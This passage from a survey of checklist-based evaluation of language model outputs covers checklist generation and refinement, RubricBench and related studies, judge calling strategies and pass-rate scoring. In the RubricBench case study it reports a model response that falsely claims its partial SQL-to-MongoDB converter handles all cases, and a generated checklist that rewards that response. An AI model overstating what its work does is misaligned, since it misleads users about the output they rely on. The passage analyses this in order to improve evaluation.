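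This strategy needs participants and sessions as well as model calls. Zhou and Tan's library doesn't collect the remarks, so users have to supply them. The work is needed only once per collection. In Zhou and Tan's small test on 100 summaries, InteractEval's checklists agreed with human marks better than CheckEval's did on three of four qualities.

### One checklist for each input, or one for all

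A checklist written for one input can include questions that a general checklist would not, such as whether the Eastbrook email is under 120 words. But its pass rate is hard to compare with pass rates for other inputs. If an email passes two of three items (67%) and a set of hotel reviews passes seven of eight (88%), the reviews may have had easier questions. Comparing systems is still fair if they all respond to the same instructions and are scored on the same checklists.

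A shared checklist applies the same questions to every text, so an evaluator can also report how often each fault occurs. For example, finding that 30% of emails to the council don't state what the writer wants would help whoever is improving the system. However, a shared checklist omits whatever is specific to one request, and some of its items may not suit every text.

*HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which evaluates long texts such as stories and reports, uses one checklist for each type of task. It divides 647 tasks into 38 types, each with four to six questions designed by hand. The whole benchmark therefore needs between 152 and 228 questions, whereas separate checklists of the same length for every task would require at least 2,588. Two screenplays are judged on the same questions, which makes their scores comparable, without including questions meant for a summary of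 an academic article.

A method can also write a new checklist for every response. In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025) first have a model outline the instruction and the response separately. The model then writes one set of items from the full response and the outline of the instruction, and another from the full instruction and the outline of the response. Because two responses to the same instruction get different questions, their pass rates would not be comparable. The method avoids this problem by having the judge answer a selection of the items and then reach its own verdict, instead of calculating a pass rate.

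Questions written from the response can also repeat the errors they are meant to detect, as Kamoi and colleagues found with question-based metrics.

There is little evidence that one strategy is best overall. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found that the most useful way to create a checklist depended on the judge and the task. In Zhou and Tan's test on replies to reviewers, direct checklists were best at separating accepted papers from rejected ones, but only the two kinds of shared checklist, deductive and inductive, significantly predicted whether a reviewer would change a rating after reading the reply.

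### Refining the draft

Whatever the strategy, the first draft usually contains repetitive, unclear or useless items. Most published methods repair it with some combination of four steps.

To remove duplicates, Zhou and Tan's library converts questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups questions with similar numbers and has a model merge each group. Similar meaning is only a rough guide, since "Is the email under 120 words?" and "Is the email over 50 words?" look alike but test different things. Rubricon uses a better criterion, which treats an item as redundant if another item would get the same verdict on every reasonable response.

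**Splitting double questions.** Rubricon's writing guide gives the example of an item that requires a response to include the Greek alphabet and state that it has 24 letters. A response with the alphabet but no count would fail despite meeting half the requirement, so the guide splits the item in two. It makes an exception for facts that are useless separately, such as the longitude and latitude of a palace.

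The models don't always follow the guide. For example, one item in the lidocaine checklist requires both a respectful tone towards traditional remedies and clear advice against relying on them for invasive procedures.

A judge must be able to apply each item using only what it is given. Rubricon's judge is given the response and one item at a time, without the instruction. An item such as "Mentions the male lead actor" of a film doesn't work, because the judge would have to know or look up who that is. The corrected item names the actor. Items also can't refer to "the items above", because the judge isn't given those items.

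Some problems appear only when a judge uses the item. One item about lidocaine said that *if* the response mentioned the drug's status as an essential medicine, it had to state that status correctly. The judge failed a response that never mentioned it. Zhou and Tan's library tests whether a model can enforce each item, and Rubricon checks how items work on sample responses.

**Selecting a subset.** Long checklists cost more to answer, and items that every response passes don't help to distinguish between them. Tkachenko and colleagues measure how well an item separates responses from a strong model and a weak one:

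strong–weak edge = pass rate of the strong model's responses − pass rate of the weak model's responses

An item's edge is the share of strong responses that pass it minus the share of weak responses that pass it. If four of five strong responses and one of three weak ones pass, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Rubricon generates five draft checklists, keeps the one with the highest average edge, and adds useful items from the other four. After the search for missing items, it deletes any item with an edge below −0.10. In the first round of refinement, the average checklist grew from 20.6 items to 31.0 and then shrank to 26.7.

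This takes nearly 2,500 judge calls per task before the refinement begins, because each item in the five drafts needs three judgements on each of eight sample responses.

Using the edge also assumes that the strong model is better at everything that matters. Suppose the strong model writes fuller emails and two of its five exceed the 120-word limit, while all of the weak model's emails meet it. The word-limit item would have an edge of 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40, and Rubricon would delete it even though the user asked for the limit. Evaluators should exempt stated requirements from such filters.

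Rubricon also removes items that an evasive response could pass. Many of these forbid something, such as "Does not fabricate data", which an empty response would pass. Yet the writing guide encourages items about common mistakes, many of which start with "Does not". Such items are safe as long as an empty response would fail the rest of the checklist.

### From first draft to final checklist

The Eastbrook email shows how the repairs work together. Suppose a model drafts six items from the instruction, then adds a seventh after comparing a good email with a bad one. The items are invented for this example.

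| Draft item | Problem | Final item |
|---|---|---|
| Is the email effective? | Vague | Does the email state its request in the first two sentences? |
| Is the email polite and under 120 words? | Double | Is the email polite? Is the email under 120 words? |
| Does the email ask Eastbrook council for a Saturday mobile library stop? | None | Unchanged |
| Does the email request mobile library visits on Saturdays? | Duplicate | Deleted |
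| Are the email's two reasons relevant to a Saturday stop? | Gives away the answer | Does the email give two relevant reasons for a Saturday stop? |
| Is the email in English? | Almost every email passes | Deleted |
| Does the email support its reasons with figures? | Rewards invention | Is the email free of figures for visitors or signatures? |

The vague item is the hardest to repair, because people mean different things by "effective". It is easy to check whether the email states the request early, but the resident never asked for that. The evaluator decided that this makes such an email effective, and anyone who disagrees should delete the item.

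The item about the two reasons gives away the answer because its wording implies that the email contains two. A judge reading an email with only one reason might find that reason relevant and say yes. With the repaired version, the judge has to count the reasons. An item can include a correct fact without giving away the answer, as Rubricon does with the actor's name. For example, "Does the summary say that the library reopens in September?" gives the judge the correct date without implying that the summary gets it right.

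The item about figures came from the comparison. The better email mentioned 300 signatures, so the model treated figures as a strength. But the resident supplied no figures, so this one must have been made up. Rubricon's prompts rule out such items because they require any specific content in an item to come from the instruction, ordinary reasoning about it, or common knowledge.

Two of the six items on the final checklist still overlap, so an email that never makes the request fails both and loses a third of its score for one omission. That penalty may be reasonable because the request is the email's main purpose, but whoever writes the checklist should choose it deliberately.

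### Checklists written by experts

In specialised fields, the main alternative is to have professionals write every item. Physicians wrote the checklists for HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and gave each item a weight. ProfBench uses checklists written by experts for tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. Tkachenko and colleagues note that such datasets can require hundreds of physicians or bankers.

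Expert checklists can be short. Those in the AI Consumer Index, which covers everyday tasks such as shopping and cooking, average seven items, about a quarter as many as Rubricon's. But longer checklists separate responses more finely and produce fewer ties, so Tkachenko and colleagues used only the HealthBench and ProfBench tasks with at least ten expert items.

Experts contribute mainly by knowing what to leave out. In one HealthBench question, a friend appears to be having a severe allergic reaction. Rubricon added an item requiring responses not to state with certainty whether this was anaphylaxis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the item because it named the condition plainly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed because it said the reaction "could be anaphylaxis". The new items put Gemini's response ahead, although Claude's had scored higher on the physicians' checklist (0.338 against 0.208), which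 had no item about diagnostic certainty. Rubricon later deleted the item, which restored the physicians' ranking.

Experts don't always write good checklist items. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks because some items were vague or hedged, and others were inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. They also found that HealthBench's human-written responses didn't score highly on its expert checklists. The responses may leave out important information, or the checklists may require more than a good answer needs.

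Tkachenko and colleagues recommend having a model draft the checklist and experts correct it. This saves most of the writing time, but experts who start from a draft may find it easier to spot a bad item than to notice a missing one.

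## Testing whether the questions are the right ones

A checklist can give a flawed text a high score because it lacks the right question or because the judge answers a question wrongly. In the library summary with the wrong reopening date, even a perfect judge will miss the error if no item covers the date. If an item does cover it, an unreliable judge may still answer yes. The score is equally misleading in both cases, but a better question would fix only the first problem, since the second requires a better judge.

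To tell the two faults apart, an evaluator can keep the judge and the texts the same and change only the checklist. Any gain in accuracy then comes from the questions. Changing only the judge shows how much the answers matter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *RubricBench* and found that the questions mattered far more.

### Changing only the checklist

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing collections, each with a label for the response that people preferred. The instructions cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was hard in at least one of three ways:

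- The instruction combined several requirements, some of them unstated.
- The worse response looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.
- The reasoning contained errors that the final answer didn't reveal.

Expert annotators wrote a checklist for each instruction, usually with four to six yes/no items. They couldn't tailor the items to the responses because they didn't see them. Two annotators worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only what both annotators agreed on. The items could include requirements the user didn't state, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people.

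Several models then judged the pairs with no checklist, with one they generated themselves, and with the human one. The table shows how often each model chose the response that people preferred; guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
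| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing generated checklist items with human ones added between 22 and 28 points for each of the seven models. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, gained only 1.6 points from its own checklists and another 27.3 from human ones. The judge also made some difference, since GPT-4o-mini was 12 points behind Gemini-3-Flash even with the human checklists.

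The gap between generated and human checklists was widest on safety. With one generation method, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs, compared with 91.3% with the human checklists. One request was for explicit, fetishistic detail about a real celebrity. The human checklist required a refusal, while the generated one checked whether the response included the details.

The gap is probably smaller in everyday use than on these pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose many of them because appearances were misleading, which is why two models did worse than chance without a checklist. On ordinary pairs, a judge is right more often without help, so a good checklist helps less.

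Generated checklists can also be worse than none. A survey by Chen and colleagues cites a study in which criteria generated by a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### Changing the judge as well

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the generated checklists were adequate but the models applied them badly. They had two people judge 100 randomly chosen pairs with both kinds of checklist, and compared their judgments with Gemini's on the same pairs.

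| Judge | Human checklist | Gemini's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Replacing Gemini with people added 7 to 9 points, while replacing the generated checklist with the human one added 29 to 31. With only 100 pairs, each figure could be off by several points, but not by 30, so the generated questions were the main problem.

The experiment lacks a condition in which people judge the same pairs without a checklist. A score of 85% in that condition, for example, would mean that the generated items had misled people, while a score of 61% would mean only that the items were useless.

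Generating more items didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of sampled checklists from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Asking the models to revise their checklists made almost no difference either. With human items instead, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% using just two chosen at random and 85.3% using up to eight.

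### Measuring overlap with a human checklist

Zhang and colleagues also compared the items directly. They used three measures, which treat the human checklist as the standard:

recall = human items matched by at least one generated item / all human items

hallucination rate = generated items that match no human item / all generated items

structural F1 = 2 × recall × (1 − hallucination rate) / (recall + 1 − hallucination rate)

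Suppose people write five items for the Eastbrook email and a model writes eight. Three of the model's items each match a different human item, so recall is 3/5 (60%), the hallucination rate is 5/8 (62.5%), and structural F1 is 0.46.

The next table compares five ways of generating checklists. TICK, RocketEval and CheckEval were described earlier, and Auto-Rubric and OpenRubric are two other automatic methods.

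| Method | Items per checklist | Recall | Hallucination rate | Structural F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3 |

(The F1 figures are slightly lower than the formula gives from the other columns, probably because they are averages over the individual checklists.)

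CheckEval recovered the most human items, about twice as many as TICK. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because people choose the qualities it starts from. But CheckEval's checklists were also more than twice as long as TICK's, which gave it more chances to match a human item.

The second measure's term "hallucination" is harsh, because the matching rule is strict. A generated item matches a human one only if essentially the same responses would pass and fail both, so the measure counts slightly broader items as hallucinations, along with sensible questions that the annotators left out. In a separate analysis, a language model rated how necessary each item was to its instruction. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to only 17.9% of generated items and 10.1% of human ones. Most "hallucinated" items are therefore probably relevant to the task, even if they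 aren't what the annotators thought essential.

The matching is also imperfect. A language model did it, and human experts agreed with its verdicts on 79% of a sample of 200 generated items. If the experts and the model each rejected about 70% of the items, kappa would be 0.50.

Higher overlap doesn't guarantee better judgements. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, OpenRubric's checklists led to the right choice in 57.8% of pairs and CheckEval's in 53.8%, although CheckEval was ahead on all three overlap measures. One missing item can decide a comparison, while a dozen may not matter if both responses would have passed them.

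Evaluators can also test a checklist by the rankings it produces. *GenRubric* (2026) scores eight models' responses to each of 700 requests, once with a generated checklist and once with an expert one, and checks whether the two rank the responses in the same order. A generated checklist can do well on this test even if its questions differ from the experts'. It can also do well by reaching the right ranking for the wrong reasons, so this test is best used together with a direct comparison of the questions.

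### When the checklist picks the worse answer

One request in RubricBench shows how plausible checklist items can reverse a verdict. A user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB queries, and wants it "to handle all the cases". No short program can do that, because too many SQL features lack a simple MongoDB equivalent.

One response offers a partial converter based on text patterns and claims that it handles everything. The other explains that full coverage is unrealistic and proposes code for a limited set of queries.

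| | Human checklist | Generated checklist |
|---|---|---|
| "All the cases" | The response must say that this is unrealistic | The response must cover all cases |
| Scope | It must state what the code supports and what it leaves out | No such item |
| Code | It must work for the stated subset | It must use particular libraries and a particular design pattern |
| Preferred response | The limited but honest one | The one that claims to handle everything |

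The model took the user's wording at face value and turned an impossible demand into a pass/fail requirement. Because the whole checklist rests on that reading, a judge that applied it perfectly would still choose the wrong response. The items about libraries and design are also unnecessary, but they did less damage.

The same thing happened with a user who asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human checklist required the response to ask for the missing rate. The generated one checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% and calculated a total scored higher than one that asked for the rate.

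In both cases, the model wrote questions about how well a response carries out the request, but none about whether the response should carry it out. Viswanathan and colleagues warn about checklists that merely repeat the instruction, and their warning applies here.

### Errors that remain with good questions

Even with human checklists, the best judge in RubricBench chose wrongly in about 15% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of error:

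- **Trading away a requirement.** A checklist required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response failed to provide it, then chose that response anyway because its explanation was better.
- **Counting instead of prioritising.** A request called for a real quarterback from the American professional league, and neither response named one. The judge chose the response that passed four of the five items, although it had failed an essential one.
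- **Inventing a tiebreaker.** Two responses about drinking enough water passed every item. The judge picked one for a reason that wasn't on the checklist.
- **Refusing to reject both.** Neither of two SQL converters did what the checklist required. The judge chose the one that compiled, though its conversion logic consisted only of comments.

The last two are partly faults of the test, which forces a choice between two responses, while the checklist has no rule for cases where both pass or both fail. The SQL example also uses the same request as the case above. If the responses are also the same, the honest one contained no working conversion code, and the human preference for it was less clear-cut than it seemed.

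### Removing one item at a time

RubricBench compares whole checklists. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, the 2025 study by Furuhashi and colleagues, examined individual items and reached a more favorable conclusion about generated questions.

The researchers used GPT-4o with six different prompts to write nearly 23,000 checklist items. The items covered pairs of responses from LLMBar and single responses from InFoBench that three experts had rated from 1 to 5. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the items and then gave its own verdict on the response. The score was based on that verdict rather than on a pass rate, so an item could affect it only by changing how the model evaluated the text.

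Testing every item would have been too expensive, so the researchers first picked out checklists that had moved the judge's verdict clearly towards or away from the human one. They then removed each item in turn and measured the effect:

effect of an item = distance from the human mark with the full checklist − distance without the item

Suppose people give a response 4 on average. The judge gives it 2.5 with the full checklist and 2.8 without one of the items. Removing the item reduces the distance between the judge's score and the human average from 1.5 to 1.2, so the effect is +0.3, and the item was lowering agreement with people.

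In the unhelpful checklists, 42.0% of the items for LLMBar and 40.7% of those for InFoBench lowered agreement. Most effects were small. On LLMBar, they were typically under 0.1 on a scale where the two possible verdicts are one point apart.

Part of this change is probably due to chance. The researchers selected these checklists because the judge's marks were unusually far from the human ones, and unusually large gaps tend to shrink when responses are scored again, whether or not an item is missing. Rescoring the responses with the complete checklist would show how much of the change occurs without removing an item.

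Furuhashi and colleagues then read the 204 items with the largest harmful effects and judged 86.8% of them to be reasonable questions. Most of the rest covered too narrow a part of the response. They conclude that the human ratings may be at fault, because people don't apply clear criteria consistently. The InFoBench ratings partly support this, since the correlation between the experts' marks was only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

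A good question can lower agreement if the judge answers it wrongly or gives it too much weight, and a 7-billion-parameter model is likely to do both. One task asked for an email to be rewritten in a more professional tone. The item "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?" appeared word for word in checklists from several prompts. It raised agreement in one checklist, lowered it in another and made no clear difference in a third. An item's effect evidently depends on the judge and the rest of the checklist, so lower agreement is poor evidence that the question itself is bad.

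### Why the two studies disagree

Furuhashi and colleagues also compared generated items with the human ones that come with InFoBench. Of 274 items, 171 appeared in both sets. Their counts can be converted into RubricBench's measures:

| | Furuhashi and colleagues | RubricBench, five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human items with a generated match | 58% (67 of 116) | 26% to 54% |
| Generated items without a human match | 34% (54 of 158) | 54% to 76% |

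Part of the difference comes from the tasks. InFoBench's human-written questions mostly restate the instruction's explicit requirements, such as a letter of about 250 words, and a model can easily produce the same questions. RubricBench favours instructions with unstated requirements and response pairs in which those requirements matter.

The matching rules differ too. Furuhashi and colleagues matched items by hand if they meant the same thing, and read the unmatched ones to see whether they made sense. RubricBench rejects any item that is broader than its human counterpart and counts every unmatched item as a hallucination. The samples also differ. The 158 generated items in the InFoBench comparison came from several prompts and were the ones with the clearest effects on the judge.

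The studies also differ on what models leave out. In InFoBench, the items that only people wrote tended to concern format, while the items that only the model wrote often covered important points that weren't in the question. In RubricBench, the models focused on surface features and missed unstated requirements. The difference may again reflect how each group of annotators worked, since RubricBench's annotators were explicitly told to look for such requirements.

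The two main results are compatible. Removing items from a checklist can show that a question is harmful, but not that a question is missing. Every item in a generated checklist may look reasonable even when the checklist lacks the item that would have decided the comparison. RubricBench therefore gives the stronger warning for difficult requests, and Furuhashi and colleagues give good reason not to discard generated items merely because they lower agreement.

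### Never written, or written and discarded

A checklist may lack an important item because the model never generated it or because someone dropped it when shortening the list. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) separated these causes in due diligence, the checking of documents before a business deal. Each of its four test tasks came with 5 to 17 documents and an expert checklist of 58 to 73 items.

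The system searched the documents in several ways and produced between 336 and 478 candidate items per task. Together, the candidates matched 87.6% of the items in the expert checklist. But when the system ranked the candidates without seeing that checklist and kept the top 60, those 60 matched only 34.9%. A selection made using the expert checklist needed no more than 60 candidates to match the same 87.6%, so the drop came from the ranking rather than the 60-item limit.

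Much of this gap comes from a weak ranking method. The method scored each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours, which favours requirements that appear often in the pool. Rare items rank near the bottom, even though they may cover something no other item does.

The study also helps explain why extra sampling failed in RubricBench. A model given the same request again mostly produces the same questions. Generating more items in the same way raised recall by at most 1.5 points, while adding a new way of searching, such as going through the contracts clause by clause or following one company's name across all the documents, raised it by 6 to 10 points.

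These figures are provisional because there were only four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the items and decided which ones matched, with no human check. Still, a single call to that model recovered an average of 78% of the expert items, far more than any method in RubricBench. The documents and a looser matching rule may explain much of the difference, but newer models may also be better at writing checklists than those RubricBench tested.

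### Can other models use the criteria?

Evaluators often have a strong model write the criteria and a cheaper one apply them. This works only if both models interpret the criteria the same way. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for four datasets. Each criterion was a named quality, such as coherence or depth, with a scoring scale, so the criteria were broader than checklist items.

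Most of the criteria resembled ones that people had already defined for the same data. Without examples in the prompt, the average overlap was 91% for the dialogues in USR, 73% for the biomedical summaries in SumPubMed, and 61% for the news summaries in SummEval.

The researchers then had other models apply the criteria written by GPT-4o and Llama to two of the datasets. On the dialogues, the models agreed well when using Llama's criteria, with alphas from 0.73 to 0.81. Agreement varied more with GPT-4o's criteria, from 0.39 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On the biomedical summaries, the models barely agreed, with alphas between −0.11 and 0.18 for every criterion from either model.

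Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that writing criteria with one model and applying them with others is unsound. The dialogue results don't support that general a conclusion. The biomedical results may not reflect the quality of the criteria, because the judges did almost as badly with human criteria. With those, their marks correlated with human marks at only −0.09 to 0.30 on the biomedical summaries, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on the dialogues. The problem is more likely to be the judges, which may have lacked the knowledge to check biomedical content. All five judges are also old models by now.

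### Five tests for a draft checklist

Researchers have begun to classify the faults in written criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) presents RIFT, a scheme that separates faults that make scores inconsistent, such as ambiguity, from faults that make them measure the wrong thing. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies the scheme to medical benchmarks, and its list of faults includes missing, redundant and bundled requirements. An evaluator can look for most of these faults with the five tests below, in the order given. The six-item checklist for the Eastbrook email is the example.

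The **coverage** test comes first because none of the other tests can find a missing question. Someone who hasn't seen the checklist writes down what a good response needs, including whether the request makes sense as it stands. Any requirement without a matching checklist item is a gap. For the email, this person might write that the Saturday stop should be an extra one. The draft checklist has no such item, so it would pass an email that offered to give up the Thursday stop in exchange.

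To test whether each item is necessary, the evaluator tries to imagine a response that fails it but would still satisfy the user. For example, an email that opens with one sentence of thanks and two of background might satisfy the resident but fail the item that requires the request in the first two sentences. The evaluator should remove that item unless they have a good reason to keep it.

Each item should test one fact, so the evaluator splits any double questions that remain. The item about two relevant reasons is arguably a double question, since an email with one reason fails it just as an email with two irrelevant reasons does. The evaluator might still accept this ambiguity, because the resident needs two reasons that would persuade the council.

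Each item should get a "yes" for a text that meets it and a "no" for the same text with only that feature changed, such as an email padded from 110 words to 130 so that it exceeds a word limit. This test is needed because judges may respond to the question more than to the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a program could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the wording of the criteria alone. Some of this predictability is harmless, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. But if a judge gives the same answer for both versions of the email, the item is useless with that judge.

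To test items by removal, the evaluator takes texts that people have already marked and scores them several times with the full checklist to see how much the scores vary between runs, then scores them again leaving out one item at a time. If removing an item improves agreement with the human marks by more than that variation, the evaluator reads the judge's answers to it. If the answers are wrong, the item needs clearer wording or the evaluator needs a better judge. If they are right, either the item measures something the human markers didn't care about or the markers overlooked it, and the evaluator has to decide which before deleting the item.

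## Answering the questions and combining the answers

Once a checklist is finished, the evaluator still has to decide how the judge will answer the items and how to turn the answers into a score. Either decision can change which system scores highest.

### One item per call, or the whole checklist at once

An evaluator can send a judge all the checklist items in one call or send each item in a separate call. Separate calls prevent one answer from influencing the next. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this influence in small models by setting all of a judge's earlier answers to yes, then all to no, and comparing its next answer in the two cases. The next answer changed more often when there were more earlier answers.

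In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave two judges yes/no items about whether responses followed their instructions. They measured how accuracy changed with the number of items per call and with whether the judge had to give reasons before its verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| How the judge answers | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All items at once, no reasons | 63.4% | 61.0% |
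| All items at once, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One item per call, no reasons | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One item per call, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Judging each checklist item in a separate call added 7 to 12 points, but Pan and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that favoured separate calls. They first had four models answer whole checklists in one pass, then discarded every item on which all four agreed, which left the items that whole-checklist judging handles worst. For the easier part of the benchmark, the answer counted as correct is the one all four models gave when they reconsidered each item individually and gave reasons.

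Newer judges show no such gap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge nine sets of human-labelled texts, using either the whole checklist at once or a separate call for each item. The two methods were equally accurate to within 5 points in 16 of the 27 comparisons. The whole checklist was more accurate in two, separate calls were more accurate in two, and seven were inconclusive. However, most of the items used graded scales, and one of the two yes/no sets averaged only two items per text, so its items had little chance to interfere with one another.

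Judging each checklist item in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as judging the items together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every item either way. At that price, separate calls are a sensible default for small or old judge models. With a current model, an evaluator can try both methods on a sample and use the cheaper one if the answers match.

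Putting several *texts* in one prompt is another way to use fewer prompts, but a riskier one. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that even the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on a text judged alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions. For star ratings, an easy task, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed.

### Reasons and quoted evidence

In Pan and colleagues' test, giving reasons before answering added 7 to 9 points in every comparison. Results elsewhere are mixed. Asking for a reason made FineSurE's keyfact matching worse, and Wei and colleagues found that small judges gained little from their own analysis. When Qwen2-7B scored whole responses from 1 to 10, writing an analysis first raised its agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 42.8% to 45.3%. Reading GPT-4o's analysis instead raised it to 60.3%, so the small model could use a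 good analysis that it couldn't write itself.

A judge can be accurate without writing out its reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. It was right on 81.0% of yes/no items about chemistry answers and 77.1% of those about health advice. The three language models, which explained their verdicts, scored 76% to 79% on chemistry and 70% to 80% on health advice, and cost 16 to 325 times as much over all nine sets. A given language model might still be less accurate if it didn't explain its verdicts.

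Evaluators can also require the judge to cite evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of scoring, has the judge write one or two sentences citing evidence for each verdict. Its configuration tests vary other settings, so they don't show whether citations improve accuracy, but citations do make answers easier to audit. In the library example, a judge could show that the reopening date is wrong by quoting "until November" from the summary and "until September" from the notice, and a program could confirm that each phrase appears in its source. If a summary omits something, the judge has no passage in the summary to quote.

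### Items that don't apply and partial answers

Some items don't fit every text. For example, the earlier item about lidocaine's status as an essential medicine didn't fit a response that never mentioned that status. Other items apply, but the judge lacks the information to answer them. Autorubric has a "cannot assess" verdict for such cases and lets the evaluator skip the item, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. With six yes answers, two no answers and two "cannot assess" verdicts, a text scores 75% if the evaluator skips the two items, 60% if they count as zero and 70% if they earn half credit.

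Skipping an item gives the others more weight. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which scores financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, limits this by redistributing a dropped criterion's weight within its own category. This keeps calculation criteria from dominating the score when few formatting criteria apply to a task.

Judges rarely abstain. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, the three language models each abstained on 12 to 29 of 5,003 items when they answered the items separately. Offering the option to abstain may have little effect, and there is no evidence here that it improves accuracy.

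Partial credit needs more than two possible answers. For some qualities, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a requirement met, 0.5 for one partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven requirements, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5/7, or 35.7%. Strict yes/no scoring would have given it 14.3%. The scale also distinguishes omissions from errors, both of which yes/no scoring would mark as "no".

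Graded answers may be harder to get right. In one Autorubric test, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on 87% of answers to a yes/no item about factual accuracy, but on 38% to 58% of answers to four graded items, where it was usually within one step of the reference. The test had only one yes/no item, so the difference could come from the item's subject rather than its format. Splitting an item into two yes/no questions often gives the same partial credit without a scale.

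### The pass rate, averaged two ways

The simplest score for a text is its pass rate:

pass rate = items answered yes / all items

To score a system over many tasks, an evaluator can average the tasks' pass rates or pool all the items. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *MARCA*, a test of web search with 52 questions, average by question. InFoBench pools the items. Zhou and Tan's library reports both, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one task has two items and another has eight:

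| | Two-item task | Eight-item task | Average by task | Average by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| System B | 1 of 2 | 7 of 8 | (0.50 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.69 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

If one task's checklist has four times as many items as another's, averaging over all items gives that task four times the influence on the final score, even though the extra length may reflect only how thorough the checklist's writer was. Averaging within each task first, then across tasks, gives the tasks equal weight, so one item on the short checklist counts as much as four on the long one. This is usually the better choice for comparing systems on what users ask them to do. If the two methods rank different systems first, the evaluator should report both results.

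### What judge errors do to a pass rate

Judge errors shrink the difference between two systems' pass rates, as Collot and colleagues showed. The formula for a single pass rate shows why:

reported pass rate = true pass rate × share of met items accepted + (1 − true pass rate) × share of unmet items accepted

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the items a text truly meets and wrongly accepts 20% of those it doesn't. A system with a true pass rate of 0.5 then has a measured pass rate of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575, and one with a true rate of 0.9 has a measured rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875. The measured gap between the systems is 0.30, although the true gap is 0.40. With this judge, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.8 and too low when it is above 0.8.

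An evaluator who has measured the judge's error rates on human-labelled items can reverse the calculation:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate − 0.20) / 0.75

The correction fails when the judge favours one system. Suppose two systems both truly pass half their items, but the judge wrongly accepts 40% of the second system's failures. The second system scores 0.675 and the first scores 0.575. Applying the same correction to both would widen this false gap.

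Pass rates from different judge models are not comparable, even on identical checklists. Pan and colleagues had three models score the same responses. When the models answered a whole checklist in one call without giving reasons, pass rates ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. Asking each question in a separate call and requiring reasons narrowed the range to 62–74%.

### Essential items, repeated facts and weights

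A pass rate treats every item as equally important. Two residents might email Eastbrook council to ask for a Saturday stop for the mobile library. One email is short and polite but asks for Sunday by mistake. The other asks for the right day but is impolite and too long. If the checklist has one item each for the day, tone and length, the first email passes two items and the second passes one, so the email that asks for the wrong day scores higher.

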